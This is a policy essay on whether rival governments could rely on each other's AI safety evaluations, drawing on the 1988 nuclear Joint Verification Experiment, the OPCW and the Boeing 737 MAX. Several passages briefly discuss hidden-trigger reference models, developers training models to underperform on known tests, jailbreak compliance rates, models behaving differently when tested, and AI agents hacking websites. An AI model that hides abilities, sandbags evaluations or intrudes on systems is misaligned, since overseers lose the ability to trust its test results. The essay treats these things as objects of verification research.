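The Reagan administration wanted to measure the yield of Soviet tests on site with a system called CORRTEX. Workers lower an electrical cable into a hole drilled about ten metres from the one that holds the nuclear device. When the device explodes, a shock wave spreads through the rock and crushes the cable, making it shorter. Instruments at the surface record the cable's length over a few thousandths of a second. A larger explosion drives a faster shock wave, so engineers can estimate the yield from how quickly the cable shortens. Methods that time the shock wave like this are called hydrodynamic.

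The administration claimed that CORRTEX was accurate to within a factor of 1.3 for tests above 50 kilotons in familiar kinds of rock. That accuracy depended on careful preparation, because an error of one metre in the distance between the device and the cable could change the estimate by about 50 kilotons. Engineers also had to choose which fraction of a second of data to use. For an American test in granite with a known yield of 62 kilotons, one time window gave an average estimate of 110 kilotons and a narrower one gave 60. They knew to use the narrower window because they had experience with that rock.

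American officials called CORRTEX a "direct" measurement. Lamb disputes this, because with both seismic methods and hydrodynamic ones such as CORRTEX, scientists infer the yield from the motion of rock and need to know how the rock behaves. They can also estimate yield by analysing radioactive debris, but this can reveal how the device works, so governments don't usually consider it for treaties.

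CORRTEX put foreign technicians a few metres from a live nuclear weapon, and the Soviet government had objected that the United States could use it for spying. It also could not measure a secret test, because a hole had to be drilled next to the explosion site beforehand.

### Two explosions in four weeks

The two governments agreed in principle on a joint experiment in September 1987, but Washington wanted to use CORRTEX and Moscow wanted seismic measurements. In December they agreed that each side would use its preferred method, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S.-Soviet Pact Calls for Joint Blast Verification System Tests*. Each would measure one or two explosions of 100 to 150 kilotons at the other's site. By then Moscow had dropped its objection about spying, before anyone had tried the American equipment on Soviet soil.

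Delegations inspected each other's test sites in January 1988, and in May the foreign ministers signed a detailed agreement in Moscow. Intrusion remained a concern, and a list of US Energy Department files at the National Archives includes a memo on intrusiveness, an evaluation of an "anti-intrusion device" and a record of data given to the Soviet side on five diskettes.

The first explosion took place in Nevada on 17 August, with several dozen Soviet scientists present. In a statement that day, the White House said it hoped the experiment would give the Soviet Union the information it needed to accept routine use of CORRTEX (Reagan Library, 1988). The second explosion followed at Semipalatinsk on 14 September. In a second statement, issued the same day with little time to study the measurements, the White House announced that the tests had shown CORRTEX to be effective and non-intrusive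 (Reagan Library, 1988).

According to Sykes, each country let the other make hydrodynamic and seismic measurements of a nuclear explosion at its test site. He complained in 1991 that the official yields of both explosions were still classified, as were the yields the governments had disclosed to each other for five earlier tests at each site. Van der Vink and Paine report that the Soviet side was willing to publish but the United States refused. A former US ambassador to the talks testified that the two governments had never agreed to release the data, and a lawsuit to obtain it ended after the Soviet Union broke up. The public estimates came from newspapers and from seismologists outside the experiment.

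### How closely the estimates agreed

The Washington Post reported CORRTEX readings of about 155 to 163 kilotons for the Nevada explosion, above the treaty limit. The Soviet news agency TASS said that distant Soviet seismic stations had measured 140 kilotons, "as planned", and that the American method had shown an American violation. US officials insisted that the explosion was below the limit. They may well have been right, since with an uncertainty factor of 1.3, even a CORRTEX reading of 163 kilotons is consistent with a true yield as low as 125.

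For the Soviet explosion, Sykes cites a New York Times report of on-site hydrodynamic measurements by both countries. In *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations* (1989), Sykes and Ekstrom estimated the yield from seismic waves, using formulas they had developed earlier. A Norwegian and a British seismologist made another estimate in NORSAR's *Yield determination of Soviet underground nuclear explosions* (1989), using recordings from stations thousands of kilometres away. They had calibrated their formula with a single 1965 Soviet explosion, whose yield they calculated from the size of its crater.

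| Explosion | Who measured it and how | Estimate (kilotons) |
|---|---|---|
| Nevada, 17 August | American team, CORRTEX | 155–163 |
| Nevada, 17 August | Soviet seismic stations | 140 |
| Semipalatinsk, 14 September | American team, hydrodynamic | 115 |
| Semipalatinsk, 14 September | Soviet team, hydrodynamic | 122 |
| Semipalatinsk, 14 September | Sykes and Ekstrom, seismic | 113 |
| Semipalatinsk, 14 September | NORSAR, seismic | 113–117 |

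The highest estimate for the Soviet explosion is only 8% above the lowest, which is close agreement for methods as different as crushing a cable and recording faint tremors in Norway. But some of this agreement was probably luck. Sykes and Ekstrom gave their estimate an uncertainty factor of 1.62 at the 95% level, which means a range of 70 to 183 kilotons. If the true yield was midway between the two on-site figures, a method with that uncertainty would come as close as theirs only about one time in seven. Both seismic studies also appeared after The New York Times had printed the on-site figures, so they weren't blind predictions. And the published record covers only two explosions, both between 100 and 165 kilotons, which is too few to show how often the methods would disagree.

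### Did the United States need CORRTEX?

In May 1988, three months before the Nevada test, Congress's technical advisory agency, the Office of Technology Assessment, published *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties*. It concluded that CORRTEX would not significantly improve on seismic methods once the Soviet site was well calibrated. Lamb reports the same figure, a factor of 1.3, for seismic monitoring of a calibrated site. Administration witnesses called the study flawed but gave no technical reasons, and the chairman of the House committee that had questioned them rebuked them for this in the published record.

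Later evidence supported the critics. In 1989 Soviet scientists published the yields of many older tests. Sykes found that the three largest closely matched his formula, which he had fitted without them. Van der Vink and Paine plotted four of the published yields against waves recorded in Norway, and all four were within a factor of 1.3.

Van der Vink and Paine argue that the administration promoted CORRTEX to avoid a complete nuclear test ban. Frank Gaffney, who had just left a senior Pentagon job, wrote in 1988 that some officials valued CORRTEX for its limitations, because time spent on it would hold off demands for a total ban. The administration also rejected a congressional proposal to put 12 American seismic stations in the Soviet Union, while complaining that seismologists had no data from there.

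These critics were not independent of one another. Van der Vink directed the Office of Technology Assessment's study, Lamb worked on it as a contractor, and Sykes sat on its advisory panel. Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, which had put its own seismic stations near the Soviet test site in 1986 and was one of the groups that sued for the secret yields. Still, the published measurements support their technical point. The administration was right that nobody had calibrated the Soviet site, but a few explosions of known yield would have been enough to calibrate it, without using CORRTEX at every test. Sykes thought CORRTEX was best used for one or a few measurements at a poorly known site, after which seismologists could estimate the yields of other explosions there from a distance.

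### What the measurements settled and what the thaw settled

The two sides returned to Geneva and wrote a new verification protocol. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, it provides for seismic monitoring of every test with a planned yield above 50 kilotons, along with hydrodynamic measurement and an exchange of data. The Senate approved the treaty by 98 votes to none on 25 September 1990, as The Reagan Vision's *Threshold Test Ban Treaty (TTBT)* records, and ratification followed on 11 December. The Soviet Union had carried out its last nuclear test on 24 October, so American teams never used the protocol to check a Soviet weapon test under the ratified treaty.

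The Center credits the experiment with bringing about ratification. It certainly showed that foreign teams could work beside a live device without the host calling a halt, that American and Soviet on-site measurements of the Soviet explosion were close, and that the explosion was about as large as seismologists had calculated from abroad. In February 1990 the new Bush administration stopped calling Soviet violations "likely" and said only that past evidence suggested some tests had exceeded the limit. Better evidence and better relations probably both contributed to that change.

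But political changes had already removed most of the obstacles. Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985, and his government let Americans install seismic stations near the test site in 1986 and accepted CORRTEX in principle before the experiment began. A Soviet foreign ministry official told Paine in 1990 that negotiators had wanted "not to offend" Washington while they sought reductions in nuclear missiles and conventional forces. Nixon and Ford had considered an uncertainty factor of two good enough for this treaty, but Reagan had decided it wasn't, even though seismology had since improved. The Office of Technology Assessment explains such changes by noting that verification is a political judgement as well as a technical one, because it depends on how much risk a government will accept.

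Neither country had to give up much to ratify the treaty, either. The United States had tested the large warheads it wanted before the limit took effect in 1976, and the head of one American weapons laboratory told the Senate in 1987 that he assumed the Soviet Union had done the same.

The scientists valued the contact with their counterparts more than the measurements. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical delegation in Nevada, thought the main result was the chance to get to know American nuclear physicists, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*. Both sides date the cooperation between their weapons laboratories from this experiment, which supports his view, although participants tend to remember famous projects warmly.

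### An AI version

The obvious participants in an AI version of the experiment would be the United States and China, which the Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes as the builders of the world's most advanced AI systems. The two countries' institutes could each use their own methods to test the same openly available models on harmless tasks, then compare scores.

Each country would choose one open model, and both teams would test the two models. With open models, neither developer would have to reveal secrets, and the teams could compare hashes to confirm they had the same version. The tasks could be harmless stand-ins like those in a proficiency test. Each side would write 200 of them and keep them sealed until the test began, so neither could practise on the full set. The tasks should be hard enough that a good team gets the model to solve about half. In 1988 the governments likewise chose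 explosions close to the treaty limit, because measuring a tiny explosion would have provided little evidence that the methods worked at 150 kilotons.

The American institute would host the first round and the Chinese institute the second. The Soviet scientists had to go to Nevada because the explosion was there, but both teams could test an open model at home. The main reason to travel would be to watch the other team at work, especially on elicitation, and to rehearse the security arrangements they would need if they ever tested a closed model together. As in 1988, the hosts would worry about what the visitors could learn, so the visitors could bring their software on a new computer and leave it behind.

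The two teams would exchange hashes of their results before seeing each other's scores, so that neither could adjust its figures to match. Suppose the American team gets the first model to solve 61% of the 400 tasks and the Chinese team gets it to solve 52%. Chance could explain a gap of at most about seven points, so the methods probably differ. The teams then swap instructions. If the Chinese team scores 59% with the American instructions and the American team scores 53% with the Chinese ones, most of the gap came from how the teams prompted the model.

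Testing two models helps separate skill from bias. If the American team scores nine points higher on both models, it is probably better at elicitation. If each team scores higher on the other country's model than the home team does, one or both may be holding back on their own model. As in any equivalence test, the institutes should decide beforehand how large a gap in scores they will accept.

### Uplift is harder to measure than yield

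An explosion has one yield no matter who measures it, so the American, Soviet and Norwegian estimates were all of the same number. Weapons uplift has no single value, because it depends on the testers' choices, such as the comparison group in the Heron 5 example. The AI experiment would avoid this problem by comparing scores on harmless tasks. But in 1988 the two governments exploded real nuclear devices and measured the quantity that the treaty limited. The AI institutes would be measuring a proxy, so they could agree perfectly on the scores and still disagree about uplift.

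Lamb's point that both methods infer yield indirectly suggests a fairer comparison. Seismologists can use cheap, distant measurements because these have been checked against explosions of known yield. The AI equivalent would be to check automated scores against trials with people, but the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues estimated the effect of AI only to within a factor of about 1.9 either way. Reagan's officials rejected seismic monitoring because of a similar uncertainty, and in the AI case it is the more expensive method that has this uncertainty.

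A calibration of AI assessments would also go out of date much faster than a seismic one. Nevada's deep rock stays hot from one test to the next, so seismologists could keep using the same correction. Even that had limits, since NORSAR's study found that tests of the same size in the northeast and southwest of one Soviet test area differed by about 0.15 magnitude units, enough to make one look nearly 50% larger than the other. But the nine-point gap between the two AI teams would depend on their particular staff, instructions and models. If Washington kept adding nine points to Chinese scores after the Chinese team had improved, it would see dangers that weren't there, much as it had mistakenly seen Soviet violations. The institutes would probably need to repeat the experiment for each major generation of models, and again when models got new software tools.

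Testing an open model that nobody has tampered with also doesn't show whether the institutes can detect concealment. Sykes calculated that a 10-kiloton explosion inside a large enough cavity in salt would send out a weaker signal than an ordinary 1-kiloton explosion. This was acceptable under a 150-kiloton limit, because the Office of Technology Assessment thought that no such trick would work above 10 kilotons. AI has no known level of ability above which hiding becomes impossible. To find out whether their methods catch concealment, the institutes would have to add the kind of reference model that hides an ability until it reads a secret phrase.

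The American and Soviet governments also had an agreed limit, which both said they had observed for 12 years. Rival governments have not drafted a comparable limit for AI. According to an analysis in War on the Rocks, the analogy between arms control and AI is "methodological, not strategic", and verification can't create a shared interest in restraint. Without an agreed limit, there would be no treaty to verify, however good the measurements. A government could even use an experiment as an excuse for delay, responding to calls for compulsory testing by repeatedly asking for more measurement research. Gaffney said some officials hoped CORRTEX would provide such an excuse.

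The AI experiment would still be worth running. It would be cheap compared with drilling shafts in Kazakhstan, and each country would learn how hard the other side's testers try, which it can't learn alone. The institutes should also publish the models, tasks, logs and scores after each round, since nothing in them would be dangerous. In 1988, seismologists outside the experiment had to rely on newspaper reports to check their estimates. With the full record of an AI round, Singapore's institute could rerun the tests and say which team's scores it could reproduce.

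## Could the United States and China rely on each other's findings?

American and Chinese officials could arrange a joint test of open models through the AI dialogue their governments began in September 2026. The first meeting took place during trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng chaired it. Later that month, Xi Jinping visited Washington, where he and Donald Trump agreed to continue the dialogue in November and to set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents.

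### From Washington to Shenzhen

The two governments described this agreement in different words. China's announcement, in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), refers to artificial intelligence. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House called the forum the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for the technology, and claimed that both leaders had adopted the term. The White House did not define an "incident". The name matters little, but a recognition agreement would require both sides to agree on the meaning of terms that are harder to define, such as uplift, threshold and model version.

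On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two countries to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This seems to be the closest either government has come to discussing mutual recognition.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for more coordination against AI's safety risks. Trump told reporters that safeguards "at least on a minimal basis" would be positive. Asked what that meant, he said he and Xi hadn't discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*.

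The most specific result concerned military use of AI, not the weapons risks that the national assessments cover. Bessent told CNBC the next day that the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes this understanding. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Neither government appears to have announced anything in Shenzhen about testing models before release.

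Officials planned the next round of the dialogue for 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. Neither side appears to have published an outcome. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

Bessent's statement covers methods but not results, so each country would still have to test the other's models itself. Before either could stop, they would need what any recognition agreement needs, including a common threshold and a compulsory test that recognition would replace. They would also need a reason to believe that each other's institutes were honest.

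Some Chinese commentary on the dialogue starts with the same gaps. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, published by 玉渊谭天, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, proposed that the two sides first agree on what counts as a major risk, because later cooperation would have no basis without a definition. It proposed that they then settle which incidents a government must report, how quickly, and what happens if it doesn't. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri argued that the two sides should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system.

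Putting the dialogue under trade officials helps because Bessent and He have their leaders' attention. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, also argued in October that official talks matter because they show approval from the top in Beijing. But the arrangement also means that trade disputes can disrupt cooperation on safety. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, and the current trade truce runs out on 10 January. Governments can hold a dialogue a month late without much harm, but a government that had given up its own tests would need the other's findings even during a tariff war.

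### What each side can test without asking

When a developer publishes a model's weights, any government can download and test the model. CAISI, the US institute, tested three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek this way and published the results in September 2025. It ran them on its own servers, so DeepSeek could not watch the tests or change the models. It compared them with four American models on 19 sets of tasks. The best American model solved over 20% more of the software engineering and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model. When testers used a common trick for getting past safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

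The hacking scores are more useful evidence about weapons than the compliance figures, because a skilled user who has a model's weights can often retrain it to remove its safeguards. CAISI did not run a trial with human volunteers, so it did not measure uplift in the sense used here.

A Chinese reader could also question CAISI's motives. Trump's AI Action Plan had instructed it to evaluate Chinese models. In its report, CAISI also counted how often the models repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used the report's release to warn against relying on foreign AI. None of this makes the scores wrong. Other institutes can download the same weights and repeat the public tests, which protects against bias better than any assurance from Washington.

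Chinese commentators tend to attribute American AI policy to rivalry. Before the September summit, according to Asia Times (2026), some argued that Washington wanted talks because it feared China was gaining an advantage, and they expected it to tighten controls on Chinese AI whatever the talks produced.

Testing without permission currently helps the United States more than China. Many of China's strongest models are open, while the strongest American ones run on their developers' servers, and OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer theirs in mainland China. Beijing can test the open models that American companies publish, but the results may reveal little about the closed ones. This advantage will last only while Chinese developers keep publishing their weights, which they may become less willing to do as their models improve. Bloomberg Intelligence estimated in October that the top Chinese models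 were about 3% behind their American rivals on benchmark scores, down from 15% earlier in the year, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026).

These tests also come too late to stop a dangerous release. Before release, or when a model stays closed, an American official would have to rely on what the Chinese side reported.

### What a reassuring report is worth

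Suppose the Chinese institute tests a closed Chinese model and tells Washington that the model gives no weapons uplift. American officials had put the chance of uplift at 10%. They believe the institute's tests miss real uplift 20% of the time and raise a false alarm 10% of the time.

If 100 of 1,000 such models give uplift, an honest laboratory mistakenly clears 20 of them and correctly clears 810 of the other 900. It therefore issues 830 reassuring reports, of which 20, or 2.4%, are wrong.

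Now suppose the laboratory hides half of its adverse results and reports "no uplift" instead. It clears 40 of the 80 dangerous models it detected and 45 of the 90 harmless models that set off false alarms. That makes 915 reassuring reports, of which 60 are wrong. If the laboratory hides every adverse result, it clears all 1,000 models, and officials learn nothing from its report.

| Adverse results hidden | Dangerous models cleared | All models cleared | Chance of uplift after "no uplift" |
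|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 830 | 2.4% |
| Half | 60 | 915 | 6.6% |
| All | 100 | 1,000 | 10% |

A laboratory's report can lose value even if the laboratory hides nothing. If American officials think it is equally likely to be completely honest or to hide everything, they should average the top and bottom rows, which also gives 6.6%. To bring the risk below 3%, they would have to put the chance of complete concealment at about 6% or less. Few American officials are likely to be that confident about a Chinese institute's report on a Chinese company, and Chinese officials would have similar doubts about CAISI.

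Better testing does little to make up for distrust. Suppose the institute improves until it misses only 5% of dangerous models. If the Americans trust it completely, the chance of uplift after a reassuring report falls from 2.4% to 0.6%. If they think there is a 30% chance that it hides every dangerous result, the chance of uplift falls only from 5.0% to 3.8%. Proficiency tests would therefore do much more to make findings reliable between allies than between rivals.

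Adverse findings, by contrast, remain just as believable when a laboratory hides some of them at random, though they become rarer. When an honest laboratory reports uplift, it is right about 80 models and wrong about 90, so the officials should raise their estimate from 10% to 47%. If it hides half its adverse results at random, it reports 40 real dangers and 45 false alarms, and the chance is still 47%.

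When an institute tests the other country's model, the corresponding worry is a false accusation. Suppose the Chinese institute reports uplift in an American model, and American officials think there is a 30% chance it would have done so whatever its tests showed. They should then put the chance of uplift at about 20%. That is much less than 47% but still double their original estimate, which seems enough to justify a quick test of their own.

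These figures depend on the assumed 10% starting point and on treating every adverse result as equally likely to be hidden. A government would probably hide the most serious results first, because exposing them would do the most harm to its developers and military plans. Reassuring reports would then be least reliable for the most dangerous models.

Officials may also be more suspicious than the evidence warrants. Qian, a researcher at GovAI, an AI governance institute, argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that Chinese models have consistently trailed American ones in evaluations, yet people in Washington keep fearing that China has some advantage the tests don't capture. She asked those who wanted a bigger lead how far ahead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. If she is right, a Chinese institute could publish excellent work for years without persuading American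 readers.

If the model is open, the Americans can test it themselves and don't need to trust the Chinese institute. A negative result from a test with the same error rates would lower the estimated chance of uplift from 10% to 2.4%.

### A disputed laboratory result

The Salisbury poisoning shows how a rival can attack a finding even when it accepts that the laboratories are competent. In March 2018 someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, and his daughter Yulia with a nerve agent. Britain's defence laboratory at Porton Down identified the agent as a Novichok, a type that Soviet chemists had developed, and the British government blamed Russia. Britain then asked the OPCW to check the identification.

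OPCW staff collected their own samples and sent them to four designated laboratories, which had all passed the proficiency tests that Russian laboratories also take. In April the OPCW confirmed Porton Down's findings. It did not say who had made the agent, because that was outside its task.

Russia had already asked for a joint investigation, but the OPCW's Executive Council rejected the idea by 15 votes to six, with 17 abstentions. Two days after the OPCW published its summary, Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov claimed that the Swiss laboratory at Spiez had found traces of BZ, an incapacitating agent that Western countries had once produced. He suggested that the OPCW had left out this finding.

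The OPCW's director-general explained to the Executive Council that the laboratory had found a chemical related to BZ, but in one of the organisation's own control samples. Russia had based its accusation on a sample meant to show that the laboratories were reliable.

The OPCW could answer the charge because it had a record of what it put in each sample. An AI institute that mixed reference models with real ones would need an equally good record and permission to disclose it quickly. But the explanation did not change Russia's position, because Russia's real objection was to the accusation based on the chemical findings. A Chinese government whose leading developer faced exclusion from foreign markets would have a comparable reason to look for faults in an American finding, and Washington would do the same if the roles were reversed.

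After the Salisbury poisoning, more than 20 countries expelled Russian diplomats in support of Britain in late March 2018, over two weeks before the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) reported its findings. They relied on British evidence and probably on their own intelligence. The OPCW's findings were most useful to governments that had not yet decided whom to believe.

### Who owns the laboratory?

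The United States has also begun to reject test laboratories because of who owns them. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) requires companies to have many electronic devices tested for radio emissions before selling them in the United States. It has long accepted results from accredited laboratories abroad, including in China, although the two countries have no mutual recognition agreement for this work. The FCC estimated in 2025 that laboratories in China tested about three-quarters of the electronics sold in the United States.

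In May 2025 the FCC voted to stop recognising laboratories that certain listed companies or foreign adversary governments own or control, including through a stake of 10% or more. That September it began proceedings to withdraw recognition from seven laboratories that it said the Chinese government owned or controlled. It also asked for comments on extending the restrictions.

These were accredited laboratories, and the FCC did not have to prove that any of their measurements were wrong. It argued that a hostile government could use its control of a laboratory to let insecure equipment through. The laboratories' work is much easier to check than a weapons finding, because an American engineer can buy the same router and measure it again. If Washington won't rely on a state-controlled Chinese laboratory to measure radio emissions, it seems very unlikely to rely on one to assess whether an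 AI model could help someone make biological weapons.

The new rule left room for other laboratories in China, including private ones. A Chinese AI evaluator that the state did not control might therefore face less suspicion than a government institute. This advantage would be smaller in practice, because weapons testing needs secret information that governments control, and Chinese authorities could still pressure a private evaluator.

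### What should rivals work on together?

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues compared the risks of different kinds of joint research in their 2025 paper *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*. They asked whether working together could make a rival's AI more capable, reveal sensitive information or give a partner the chance to do harm, for example by hiding a back door in shared software. They found common protocols and ways of verifying what others are doing with AI particularly suitable for cooperation. They warned that evaluations of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear abilities could leak national security information to the other side.

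That puts weapons testing among the riskier subjects. But the paper leaves out the benefits of each kind of cooperation. A risky exchange could still be worthwhile if it stopped one government from overlooking a serious danger, so the findings are more useful for deciding where to begin than for judging what matters most.

Beijing wants more countries involved. Its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative supported discussions within the United Nations on an international body to govern AI. In 2025 China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, and at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026 it formed AI partnerships with 28 nations, mostly from the Global South. The Chinese commentary on the November dialogue likewise called for more countries to have a voice, on the grounds that all of society would bear the consequences of dangerous models. This is a fair argument for giving more countries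 a say in the rules, especially those that will use AI without building it, but a weaker one for letting them handle weapons tests, which could leak. Many American officials also suspect that China wants a UN body because it expects to have more influence there.

The Trump administration rejects global AI rules. In September Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and rejected any "globalist scheme of control". In Shenzhen, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). The strongest reason for the American position is that international rules could bind US companies more tightly than Chinese ones, because journalists and courts can examine what US companies do, while outsiders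 would struggle to check whether Chinese companies comply.

Yet Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* also reports Trump as saying that both leaders want regulations. The two positions are compatible if he objects to an international regulator but not to national safeguards. Mutual recognition could satisfy that objection, because each country would keep its own laws and thresholds, and two governments can sign an agreement without creating a body above them. The main barrier is therefore distrust of each other's reports, which would remain even if American views on global governance changed.

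Specialists who follow the talks expect modest results. In an AFP interview before Shenzhen, Chan called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. James Andrew Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis, who has negotiated with China, thought arms control was the wrong model for now, because the two sides see the risks differently and lack the data to negotiate it. He preferred standards, principles and guidelines. But Fudan University (2026), written after Trump's visit to Beijing in May, called the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI promising.

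### What could survive the rivalry

The arithmetic above suggests one safe rule for rivals, which is to act on the other country's adverse findings about its own models and ignore its reassurances. Every honest Chinese warning would make the United States safer, and the United States would lose nothing if no warnings came.

Mutual reliance would be difficult because each government would be reporting its own companies. If a Chinese warning led directly to a US ban, Chinese officials would have a strong reason not to send one. They would be more willing if the danger could also harm China, or if American researchers were likely to discover it anyway. Such discovery is often likely for open models because anyone can test them, so a government that kept quiet would gain only a little time.

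Exchanging methods but not findings is closer to what Bessent described. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace suggested technical exchanges on how to evaluate the risk that people lose control of AI systems and how to test systems that may behave differently once they recognise a test. Both countries need answers to these questions, and the work wouldn't require anyone to discuss how to make a weapon. Sheehan added that such exchanges could improve safety practices without immediately requiring binding restraints on both sides.

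Sharing even methods carries some risk. Elicitation techniques can make a model more useful, so an institute that shared its best ones might help a rival's developers. A developer that knew the exact test questions could train its model to do badly on them. The institutes should therefore keep the questions secret and exchange test designs, such as how to choose a comparison group or check an automated grader. Each could then judge the other's methods without having to trust any particular result.

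The two governments could also agree on a scale of risk without agreeing on where any model belongs on it. If "level 3" meant the same degree of help to the same kind of novice in both countries, officials would at least understand each other's warnings. This would probably be easier for cyber attacks than for biological weapons, because the governments can describe levels of hacking skill using dummy computer systems, while a precise biological scale might reveal which steps amateurs find hardest.

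Sharing information about incidents would be a simpler place to start. Chan suggested "selective sharing", beginning with limited information about incidents of concern and even with discussions based on public reports. After OpenAI's agents hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal, the researcher Christopher LaRoche pointed out in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that it was unclear how Washington or Beijing would persuade the other that a similar intrusion was not a deliberate attack. A phone line lets a government send the model's name, the times of the intrusion and the addresses it came from, which the other side can compare with its own records, although this can't prove that the intrusion was not deliberate.

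The same channel could carry warnings about each other's models. If Chinese testers found that an American model gave unusual help with a weapon, they could send the model version and a harmless test that pointed to the problem, and CAISI could run it within days. Whoever receives the message would need the authority to order that test. Stephen Wu, an investor, told AFP that whether the channel works would depend partly on who is at each end, and the two governments do not appear to have answered that question.

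## What happens when a recognised model turns out to give weapons uplift?

Suppose Britain accepted an American finding in March that Heron 5 solved 28% of an agreed set of tasks, well below the 35% threshold. In July a university team gets the model to solve 46%. The American institute may have made a mistake. The team may have found a better way to draw out an ability that Heron 5 already had. The developer may have changed the model or loosened its safeguards after the test. Or the institute may have hidden the true result, as the Moscow anti-doping laboratory did. Britain would want to restrict Heron 5 in every case, but how it should treat the institute depends on the cause.

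If the developer kept a copy of the March version, officials can test it with both the institute's original method and the university team's. The scores would look roughly like this.

| Cause | March version, original method | March version, new method | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory error | 41% | 46% | Fix the fault and recheck findings that share it |
| Better elicitation | 28% | 46% | Retest other models, including those that other institutes cleared |
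| Model changed | 28% | 28% | Go back to the March version and tighten the rule for updates |
| Concealment | 41% | 46% | Stop accepting the institute's findings and investigate |

Error and concealment produce the same test scores, so officials need the logs to tell them apart. If the grading program was faulty, anyone can find the wrong marks in the logs, probably for other models too. If somebody altered the logs, they won't match the hashes that the institute sent on the day of the test. The tests run with safeguards off, so officials would have to repeat the red-teaming to find out whether the developer had weakened a filter.

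Whether the institute made an error or elicitation has since improved depends on when the technique became available. If the university team's technique had been published by February, the institute should have tried it. If the team invented it in June, every institute's findings are in doubt, and it would be unfair to suspend only the American institute.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Real cases can have several causes. European regulators relied on American certification of part of the Boeing 737 MAX's flight controls. Two of the airliners later crashed within five months of each other, killing 346 people.

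The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) must approve foreign aircraft before European airlines can fly them, but an agreement with the United States lets it leave much of the examination to the FAA. EASA's *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021) says its staff concentrated on the main new features that others had pointed out to them, difficult compliance questions, and differences between European and American rules. They looked closely at the new engines and cockpit displays, but nobody had adequately told them that MCAS, software that could push the nose down automatically, was new or critical. The FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017, and EASA approved it the same month.

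MCAS, the 737 MAX's automated flight-control software, relied on a single sensor. On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX with a faulty sensor crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people. The FAA responded on 7 November by ordering changes to pilots' instructions, and EASA adopted the order the same day. The aircraft kept flying, and on 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed near Addis Ababa, killing 157 people.

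On 11 March 2019 the FAA told foreign authorities which improvements to the Boeing 737 MAX it was reviewing, and China ordered its airlines to stop flying the aircraft. EASA grounded it in Europe on 12 March, citing similarities between its two crashes. Canada and the United States followed on 13 March. Waiting for the FAA would have delayed China by two days and Europe by one, but neither could have known on 11 March that the delay would be so short. A recognition agreement should never make a state wait for the issuing state to admit a mistake.

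The FAA then invited outsiders to review its own work on the flight controls. An independent chair led 28 people from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign authorities, including China's, and the FAA chose staff who had not worked on the certification. In *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (Joint Authorities Technical Review, 2019), the reviewers asked whether poor communication was partly to blame when MCAS went from relatively benign to much more aggressive. Boeing had designed it for tight turns at high speed and later modified it for low speeds. Shepardson and Freed (2019) reported in *FAA failed to properly review 737 MAX jet anti-stall system* that the reviewers found nobody had evaluated MCAS as a complete function in the documents the FAA received.

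The reviewers also concluded that the FAA had followed its rule for modified aircraft, which worked for individual changes but not for their cumulative effects. An AI developer that compares each update only with the previous one would also miss cumulative effects.

EASA did its own review before letting the 737 MAX fly again. AirlineRatings' *European safety agency gives green light to 737 MAX* lists conditions that EASA set soon after the grounding: investigators had to understand both accidents, EASA had to approve and require the design changes, and it had to finish an independent review of the wider design. EASA also required new pilot training. EASA says about 20 of its experts worked on the case for some 20 months.

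Regulators found problems beyond MCAS. A failure in one bundle of wires could have moved the tail's stabilizer without a command, so Boeing had to separate the wires. EASA banned one type of precision flying in Europe because simulator tests did not fully support it. When EASA's pilots flew some failure scenarios in Boeing's simulator, the results differed from those in Boeing's documents.

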